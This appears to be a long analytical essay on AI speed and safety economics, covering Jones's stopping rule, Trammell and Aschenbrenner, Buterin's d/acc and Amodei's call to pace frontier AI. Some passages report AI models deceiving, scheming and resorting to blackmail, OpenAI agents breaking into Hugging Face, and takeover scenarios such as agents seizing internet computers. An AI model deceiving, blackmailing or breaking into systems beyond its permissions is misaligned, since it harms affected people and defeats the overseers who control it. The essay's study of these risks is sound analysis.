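Jones assumes that people are safe if they leave AI switched off. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner instead start from a world already endangered by nuclear weapons and the means to engineer diseases. They argue that in such a world, faster technological progress can make long-term survival more likely.

Suppose a dangerous stage of technology lasts 100 years and carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, for a total risk of about 10 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 5 percent. Stopping partway through would be the worst choice, because the annual risk would continue indefinitely and catastrophe would eventually become nearly certain.

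Moving faster helps only if a safer period lies ahead, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect one because richer societies should spend more on safety. As in Jones's stopping rule, when people grow richer, another dollar of consumption means less to them and their lives are worth more. Society therefore does best to adopt risky technologies at first and later to give up more and more consumption for safety, so the yearly risk rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the model, the risk falls fast enough to allow permanent survival only if curvature is above 1, the same assumption that makes Jones's planner refuse most gambles.

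The benefit of hurrying is small in their example. They set today's risk at 0.1 percent a year and curvature at 1.5, and the risk starts to fall in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, so a leap that carried more than about a 1.1 percent chance of extinction would do more harm than good.

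That matters for AI because much of the danger may come from building a superintelligence rather than from living with existing technology. If each new step carries a fixed risk, taking the steps faster doesn't change the total risk, but stopping before a dangerous step reduces it. If rushing makes a step riskier, moving faster can increase the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good safety policy makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

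Their argument can also fail if dangerous technology speeds up while protection does not, or if governments spend far too little on safety for a long time. A critic in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early version of the paper, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The objection has some historical support, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept building warheads as they grew richer.

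Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one for speeding up AI in particular. They also say that their work is not a case against regulating risky technologies.

### What safety is worth

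If someone is going to build advanced AI anyway, people can still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease that could have killed about 0.3 percent of them. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

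In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of its output on safety every year for the decade, even if it gives no weight to the welfare of future generations. Across ten million runs with different assumptions, the best share to spend averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

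These figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. The equation seems to count the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. Even the first dollar spent, which reduces the risk most, would provide a benefit of about 41 cents.

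Heavy spending would be worthwhile if the risk were higher. At 5 percent, the median in the 2023 survey, spending a year's output over the decade would cost each person $85,000 and remove a risk valued at $125,000. Spending could also be worthwhile at lower risks if the first safety projects were much more effective than Jones assumes, which is plausible because so little money has gone into them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. One percent of American output is almost 3,000 times as much. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the far future.

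### Slow gains, unequal gains and rivals

Jones chose 10 percent growth as a generous assumption about AI. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he now expects AI to add only modestly to growth for at least a decade or two. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain of tasks. Computers already do some tasks almost instantly, but the slowest links limit output, so large gains must wait until AI can do nearly every task. The dangers might arrive sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system. If AI added 3 percentage points to growth, the stopping rule would allow a yearly risk of no more than 0.5 percent.

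A planner who doesn't know the risk can do badly even by following the rule correctly. Suppose utility is logarithmic and the extinction risk is equally likely to be 1 or 2 percent a year. The best plan is then to run AI for between seven and eight years. If the planner knew the true risk, the best plan would be to run it for 40 years at 1 percent, or not to run it at 2 percent, so research that measured the risk would be extremely valuable.

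Using an average value of life also hides disagreement between people with different incomes. At a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone with half the average income and 13 to someone with twice the average. If AI brought 10 percent growth and a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction, only the poorer person should want to start it. If the risk were 1 percent, the average person should want to start it too, but the richer one still should not. This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. No risk would be worth taking for workers who lost their jobs to AI and owned no share in it, because they would face the same risk of death for no gain.

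By this reasoning, the wealthy people who run AI companies should be among the most cautious. But Growiec and Prettner suspect that the few political leaders and chief executives who will probably make the decision have unusually little fear of existential risk, and that competition may push them to gamble anyway.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replace the planner with companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the winner's AI is more dangerous. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good, because a company that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still face the danger from its rivals' AI. Merging companies can reduce the danger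 in some versions of the model, but it would concentrate power, which is one of MacAskill's main worries.

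## Vitalik Buterin: speeding up protective technology first

Charles Jones's planner can only switch AI on or off. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to choose which technologies to speed up, putting protective ones ahead of those that help attackers. He developed this position partly in reply to people who want nearly all technology to arrive sooner.

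### The case for speeding up almost everything

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known statement of that view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that only technology can keep an economy growing, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. People responded to starvation with the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution and to pandemics with vaccines, so he thinks more technology can solve any material problem. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the value it produces, while the rest goes to everyone else.

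Andreessen concludes that slowing AI will cause preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder." His list of recommended thinkers includes Kurzweil and two leading accounts from effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants to bring the benefits of technology sooner.

Buterin accepts the accelerationists' best argument, which is the historical record. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The world wars, the 1918 flu and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward show up as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine outweigh them, in poor countries as well as rich ones. He also thinks people have died because regulators approved drugs and vaccines too slowly. For both reasons, anyone who wants to delay a technology needs a strong case.

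But Andreessen credits markets and invention with repairs that also required political action. London's air became cleaner after the Great Smog of 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering, because people decided to fix these problems and governments agreed on rules. They also had years to do it. An invention that killed everyone would leave nobody to invent a remedy, so a long record of repaired mistakes is weak evidence about that kind of mistake.

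Andreessen counts the lives that would be lost through delay but does not weigh them against the risk of catastrophe, whereas Bostrom's calculation includes both. Andreessen calls "existential risk" one of the names of a campaign against technology, and he asserts that people will always be technology's masters. He does not explain why that should hold for machines more intelligent than people.

### Why Buterin makes an exception for AI

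Buterin sees AI as a new kind of mind that may overtake the human one, which makes it more like the rise of humans over other animals than like the printing press or the airplane. A superintelligence that turned against people might leave no survivors, whereas a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably leave some.

Buterin is almost as worried about who would control AI. In 2023, OpenAI served more than 100 million people with about 500 employees. He fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, run an entire country. Past dictators had limited attention and had to work through other people, so opponents could usually regroup somewhere, but a dictator with AI could watch everywhere.

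Buterin thinks a good future has to leave people safe, healthy and in charge of their own lives. He once asked people to name a depiction of a world with superintelligence that they would want to live in. The most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live for centuries in comfort while AIs called Minds make the important decisions. Buterin thinks even those humans are little more than pets.

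This standard makes him suspicious of plans to put one trusted organization in charge of advanced AI. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would prefer a single body to have a monopoly on advanced AI for ten years or everyone to wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The respondents selected themselves, so the polls are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

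He also doubts that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers try to prevent any one version of its software from dominating the network. The leading version's share fell from above 70 percent to under 45 only because people worked to reduce it. The strongest of several self-improving superintelligent machines could pull ahead before anyone restored the balance.

Like Kurzweil, Buterin hopes people will eventually merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces. Until then, he wants developers to build tools that respond constantly to their users. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that he repeated the point in February 2026, when he told the creator of an autonomous AI agent that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world.

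### Defense without a ruler

Buterin calls his program d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. These ideas are connected because people who can easily defend themselves have less need for a powerful protector. His favorite example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and democratic. Where attack is easy, he expects war until the strongest party takes over.

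In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) imagines a new virus in 2042. Pocket devices detect it in the air within a day of scientists sequencing its genome, and hospitals anywhere can make a vaccine from public instructions within weeks. Most people do nothing special, because buildings already filter their air. About 60 percent follow advice to wear a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months.

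Some invented numbers show why such partial measures could be enough. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Clean air cuts that to 1.5, which still lets the virus spread. If 60 percent of people follow the advice and infect nobody, but the air is unfiltered, each case leads to an average of 1.2 more, and the virus still spreads. With both measures, the figure is

3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

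and the outbreak shrinks without lockdowns or mandates. Buterin has put money into this vision. A fund called Balvi, which he created after an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency, pays for open-source work on vaccines, testing and early detection.

In cybersecurity, his examples include phone chips that stay secure when the rest of the phone is hacked, and browsers that confine each program so that it can't read a user's files. He also promotes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove, for example, that they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are. A website could use these proofs to block fake accounts without collecting anyone's identity.

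Defending against false information is harder because people often disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin admires Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds a correction to a post only when users who normally disagree with one another find it helpful, so no central office decides what is true.

### Liability and a weekly signature

After the 2023 essay, people who worry about AI safety objected that superintelligence might be only about six years away, while good defenses could take decades. They argued that speeding up defenses would therefore not be enough, and that someone would also have to slow down dangerous technology. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism he received, and he answered it in the 2025 essay.

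His first proposal is legal liability for harm caused by AI. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does and liability would lead them to demand systems that stay under their control. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also make the companies that build and offer AI liable. More unusually, he suggests extending liability to the owners of computers or other equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a disaster. A laboratory would then have a strong reason to secure its DNA synthesizer, since it might have to pay for any harm an AI did with it.

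Liability works best for medium-sized harms. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, however many people its AI kills, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Buterin also concedes that liability would have little effect on armies, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

If Buterin were convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stopped them unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep one country's data centers running without keeping everyone's running. That would make it hard for a government to exempt its own army, which ordinary regulation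 usually allows.

A training run that takes three months would take two and a half years with a tenth of the computing power, and 25 years with a hundredth, as long as the developer could not take over other users' share. A pause of one or two years is also close to the best length in some of Bostrom's scenarios.

The scheme is awkward for someone who distrusts central power, because any of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. A shutdown would also take away the AI that defenders were using to find weaknesses and design vaccines. Buterin admits that both proposals are stopgaps. He thinks that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today, so the value of a pause depends on the defenses people build during it.

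### What the principle assumes

Bostrom named the underlying principle "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks. The idea is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that protection arrives first. Kurzweil has the same aim when he calls for building defenses alongside new technology.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a complete defense against it in 14, and that each year in between carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.

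| What people speed up | Danger arrives | Defense arrives | Chance of catastrophe before the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 14 | 19% |
| Everything, to twice the pace | Year 5 | Year 7 | 10% |
| Only the danger | Year 5 | Year 14 | 37% |
| Only the defense | Year 10 | Year 7 | 0% |

The second row partly supports Andreessen, since general acceleration nearly halves the risk by shortening the dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar argument. But speeding up only the defensive technology reduces the risk much more, if people can identify that technology and change the order in which it and the dangerous technology arrive.

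Michael Nielsen, the physicist who took part in the 1998 debate over Vinge's ideas, explains why both assumptions are open to doubt. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he describes a personal crisis in which he considered giving up technical work and taking his book on neural networks offline. He quotes John von Neumann's 1955 warning that helpful and dangerous techniques are closely related in every field, and that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs."

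Von Neumann's "never" is too strong, since it is hard to see how anyone could attack a city with clean indoor air. But his warning fits research that produces general knowledge. Scientists trying to make mice infertile accidentally created a much deadlier form of mousepox, and later work produced a version that could kill even vaccinated mice. Nielsen reports the concern that a similar change could make human smallpox as lethal. Someone sorting projects into protective and dangerous ones would have had no obvious reason to stop the first experiment. Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify, but he thinks the clear cases are common enough to be worth pursuing.

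Nielsen partly agrees with Buterin about the order of inventions. An effective missile shield would have very different consequences if countries built it before they had many long-range missiles rather than after. But he asks whether science will uncover "recipes for ruin," cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He expects that it will if institutions stay as they are, and that superintelligence would make the discovery happen sooner. He doesn't offer a full argument for this, and he thinks people's answers depend largely on their training, because physicists and chemists, unlike most economists, have seen how much power can lie hidden in ordinary matter.

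Some of these recipes might have no defense. Nielsen's extreme example, which he considers implausible, is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He is more worried about tiny machines that copy themselves out of control. In the example above, if no defense could arrive, a 5 percent yearly risk would become a 92 percent risk over 50 years. The only protection would be to keep people from discovering the recipe, which requires the kind of control over research that Buterin wants to avoid.

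Nielsen also argues that the basic danger is how much power a technology gives to anyone, whether a machine or its user. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm in the hands of a doomsday cult. Brain-computer interfaces might help people resist a rogue AI but also give some of them new ways to hurt others. Buterin's long-run plan therefore has the same weakness as Kurzweil's wish to share AI's powers widely.

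Even when people know which technology is protective, they may not build it. An online essay, *reply to vitalik on d acc*, objects that d/acc depends on a culture in which builders choose the right projects and win approval for doing so. Incentives shape culture, and that culture might have to last for centuries. Buterin agrees that the profit motive alone will not lead people to build the right technologies. He has spent years designing ways to fund projects that help everyone but earn little, such as open-source vaccines. Liability would also help by making it expensive to neglect defense.

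### A test on software flaws

Cybersecurity is a good test of Buterin's approach, because AI that finds a software flaw helps both those who want to fix it and those who want to exploit it.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) says he thinks defenders can come out ahead because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check software before they release it. He thinks they also have more to gain from AI, since a skilled team of attackers could already break into almost any organization without it. Casey Ellis, who also works in security, expects the opposite because defenders are slow. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated the software that depends on it. Attackers don't need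 a committee's approval and can use AI to strike tens of thousands of such targets at once.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) gives counts from the security firm VulnCheck. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent, which is mildly reassuring because AI has not made the average flaw more likely to be used in an attack. But at that rate, the number of exploited flaws still roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400, and attackers may yet exploit some of the newest ones.

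The record of repairs favors Ellis more clearly. In a post marking a year since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a national government, then announced Project Glasswing in April to head off a cybersecurity crisis. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent had a recorded fix. Maintainers may have repaired others without anyone updating the ledger, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

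These figures suggest that whether AI protects people depends on the whole process, from finding a flaw to installing the repair. Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they can keep up with the repairs. On Buterin's principle, the most urgent work is now in the slower steps, such as writing and testing fixes, replacing old systems and proving mathematically that important programs lack certain kinds of flaws.

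The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 give reason for both hope and concern. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said they had told the US government first and saw no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. But a less responsible developer might have kept such a discovery for its own use.

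Encouragingly, a replacement already existed. Cryptographers had spent years designing "post-quantum" codes to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies say their findings do not affect the newer US standards for these codes. This is the best recent evidence for Buterin's second assumption, because people built a defense before they needed it, and it appears to protect them against a danger they had not prepared for.

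But a new code protects only the systems that adopt it, so anyone slow to switch will be in the same position as the airport with Windows XP. Even Anthropic and OpenAI do not plan to finish switching until the first half of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that US agencies and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, had already urged everyone to move quickly.

### Who should be ahead

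The cryptographic findings are also relevant to a dispute Buterin joined a week before the announcement. The writer Scott Alexander had defended what he calls "plan C," in which the AI companies most concerned about safety race to build dangerous AI first. They would then pause, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is functionally the same as a nationalist plan to win the AI race, since both depend on the right people getting there first. He uses Alexander's own distinction between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, and weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin places a lead in AI in the second group. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he adds that if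 several companies followed the plan, each could see the others as a threat, and the result would be an arms race. He claims only medium confidence in his argument.

Alexander's answer appears in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His first choice is a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He and Buterin therefore disagree mainly about what to do if bargaining fails.

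Buterin would rather spread defensive tools widely, with cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He also sympathizes with developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model independently. Open weights let a small hospital or a poor country search its own software for flaws without a foreign company's permission. They also give attackers the same ability, without the monitoring that companies can provide when they keep their weights private.

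The events of December are a difficult case for Buterin. Two companies could keep the details of the weaknesses secret because their unreleased models were ahead of everyone else's, and Mowshowitz warns that some discoveries could be terrifying if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. But Saxe estimates that open models are only a few months behind closed ones, which gives maintainers about that long to fix the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's ledger before anyone can download a model that can find them.

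## Dario Amodei: from a forecast of cures to a call for slower development

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the two companies whose secret cryptography findings are a difficult case for Buterin. He used to be a biologist, and he has personal reasons to want medicine to advance faster. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In 2024, Amodei forecast that AI could defeat most diseases within about a decade. He still thinks so, but since September 2026 he has also been asking companies and governments to slow AI development.

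### What a country of geniuses could not do

*Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024, describes how the world might look if everything goes right with "powerful AI," a term he prefers to AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person could do through a computer, including directing laboratory experiments. It can work alone for days or weeks, and its developer can run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

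Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, which is what he takes "the Singularity" to mean. He also rejects the opposite idea, that more intelligence would add little. Extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He names five things that could run short.

One limit on what intelligence can achieve is the speed of the physical world. Cells grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. A lack of data is another limit. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories, and to choose among them they need a bigger accelerator more than cleverer theorists. Some systems are also too complex to predict. If a small error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a million times more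 precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. People impose limits too, through laws, habits and fears, which Amodei thinks have held back nuclear power. The laws of physics also set limits that no amount of intelligence can get around.

He expects AI to loosen most of these limits eventually, for example by finding ways to learn from cells what scientists now learn from live animals. In 2024, he also thought AI would probably help build better AI, but he expected the same limits to make the effect smaller than many people imagined.

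### Fitting a century of biology into a decade

Amodei's forecast for medicine rests on the claim that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He estimates that scientists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. At ten a year, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 major discoveries, which would take people 50 to 100 years without AI.

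His evidence is that the same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defense system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Both observations are good evidence that cleverer researchers would have found some things sooner, but weaker evidence for a factor of ten, because a scientist with one great discovery also attracts more money and better students, and a missed connection is much easier to see afterward.

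Most of the gain from AI would have to come from running many more projects at once, not from making each one ten times as fast. Suppose a treatment takes six years of thinking and four years of experiments and trials. AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 4.6, and AI that thinks a thousand times as fast cuts it only to about four. Because projects can run in parallel but each still takes years, Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very skeptical of a hundred years in one. Parallel work helps less when each discovery depends on the one before, but he thinks many discoveries, perhaps most, are independent.

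Amodei argues that clinical trials, which look like the hardest limit to overcome, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and the statistics support him. Researchers need about 3,100 people to reliably detect that a drug cuts deaths from 50 percent of patients to 45 percent. If it cuts deaths to 10 percent, a few dozen are enough. But a trial that small would probably miss a dangerous side effect that occurs in one patient in a thousand, and no trial can quickly show what a drug does after ten years.

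The results he considers possible include treating nearly all infectious diseases, preventing Alzheimer's, and reducing cancer cases and deaths by at least 95 percent. The cancer figure is higher than his own method supports. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. A century at that pace would reduce them by about 87 percent, and a 95 percent reduction would take almost 150 years.

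He also suggests that people could live to 150, because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century and might do so again. Like Kurzweil's forecast for aging, this extends a trend that, as Amodei acknowledges, came largely from fewer children dying. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected a far smaller gain by 2100, even with rapid AI progress.

### Less certain outside the laboratory

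Amodei expects similar progress against mental illness, because brain research depends on the same kinds of discovery. He thinks AI could help cure most cases of depression, addiction and schizophrenia, and could make ordinary life richer for people without a mental illness.

Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on institutions and human choices. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 a person would grow to about $12,400 after ten years, close to China's level, but only about $5,000 after five.

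Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor peace and democracy, since it would improve propaganda and surveillance as well as medicine. He wanted a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its rivals, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. This is a plan to win the kind of race that Vinge feared could end in extinction.

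Amodei thinks people would still find meaning if machines did everything better, because meaning comes mostly from relationships and most people already aren't the best in the world at anything. He finds income a harder question. People can earn a living while AI does only 90 percent of a job, but he expects that to end eventually, and he has no settled view of what should replace wages.

The essay closes with Iain Banks's Culture novels. Amodei thinks the values of the Culture, the society they depict, tend to win because fairness and cooperation build on themselves. Buterin saw the humans in that society as little more than pets. Amodei and Buterin could therefore agree on every medical forecast and still disagree about whether the outcome was good.

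### The forecast two years later

The five to ten years in Amodei's forecast begin when powerful AI arrives. By his account, it had not arrived by June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that its arrival was likely if progress continued for only another year or two.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems, which AI now does regularly. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) describes a larger result, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

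Amodei's framework helps to explain why mathematics came first. A mathematician needs no animals, patients or permits, and a computer can check the answer. The results are strong evidence that AI can supply the intelligence his forecast requires, but much weaker evidence of how soon cures will follow, because most of the limits that slow medicine don't apply to mathematics.

Medicine has changed far less. In June, Amodei still wrote about faster medical progress as something to come. He expected many more drug candidates to reach regulators because of AI, and he urged regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments. Drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through American and European regulation.

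At that pace, a drug that entered the process on the day Amodei published his 2024 essay would reach patients in late 2031 at the earliest. The state of medicine in 2026 is therefore little evidence for or against his forecast. In September, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which means by 2036 at the latest. Unless regulators move faster, the cures would have to enter the process by about 2029 to meet that date.

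The dangers might arrive before the cures, as Jones also warned, since a cyberattack needs no clinical trial.

### Five dangers, and who controls them

Amodei turned to those risks in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would have five worries. The newcomers might have goals of their own and take over. They might obey anyone, including terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put most people out of work or concentrate wealth in very few hands. The world might also change so fast that other problems followed.

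Amodei disagrees with people who say a machine trained to follow instructions has no reason to rebel. He answers that AI models have already deceived, schemed and resorted to blackmail despite their training. He also disagrees with people who say rebellion is practically certain. They argue that power helps with almost any goal, so training on many tasks will teach a model to seek it. He thinks this argument wrongly assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal. By his account, models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from human writing, and later training mostly selects among them.

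That makes disaster less certain, but some of those characters could still be dangerous. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that humans deserve to die for how they treat animals. Amodei calls misalignment a real risk but not a probable one "from first principles," and he says "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. His distrust of theory also weakens his optimism, because if the results of training can't be predicted from first principles, nobody can be sure that careful training will succeed.

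Amodei is hopeful mainly because he thinks people can change the odds of a good outcome. In 2024, he said he talked more about risks than benefits because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's actions could greatly change the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

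This is a fair objection to calculations such as Jones's first model, which treats the yearly risk as given. But the benefits also depend on choices, as Amodei's worries about drug regulators and democracy show. Many different people make these choices, and even the most careful company controls only its own models.

### From publishing tests to blocking models

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly supported laws that made AI companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei thought stricter rules would probably miss the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how much damage AI could do to computer security.

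In June, Amodei proposed that the US government regulate powerful models as it regulates airplanes. Independent testers would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favoritism. He added that AI might eventually resemble nuclear material more than airplanes and need stricter rules.

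In the same essay, Amodei asks medical regulators to move faster by accepting AI simulations in place of slow experiments once the simulations work. He therefore wants more caution about AI itself and less about the medicines it helps create, which is similar to Buterin's idea of choosing which technologies to speed up. For workers, he suggests insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and long-term income support if the jobs don't come back.

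### The letter and the slowdown

The next push came on July 28, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. It is also a necessary first step, because no country will trust an agreement it can't check.

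Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase for his September essay and gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In 2024, he had expected this effect to be smaller than people imagined. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

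He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, but keep their controls on chip exports.

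When others called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying 2023 models to prevent later dangers, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study them to learn how to prevent this behavior. Bostrom has a similar reason for wanting to pause late. But this reasoning applies only to technical research. Amodei complained in June that Congress can take several years to act, and a pause in 2023 would have given Congress some of those years.

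The November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and evaluators inside the company would check that its safeguards worked as described. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release. It could also stop models from passing certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved enough to match.

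Amodei's newest proposal, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), is that a company wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using a significantly better model to help build its successors. The wait, which a government agency could lengthen, is meant to prevent AI from building its own successors, one after another, without people understanding what it is doing.

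Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei said the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems.

### How much time a wait would buy

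Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. His waiting period would add much less time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

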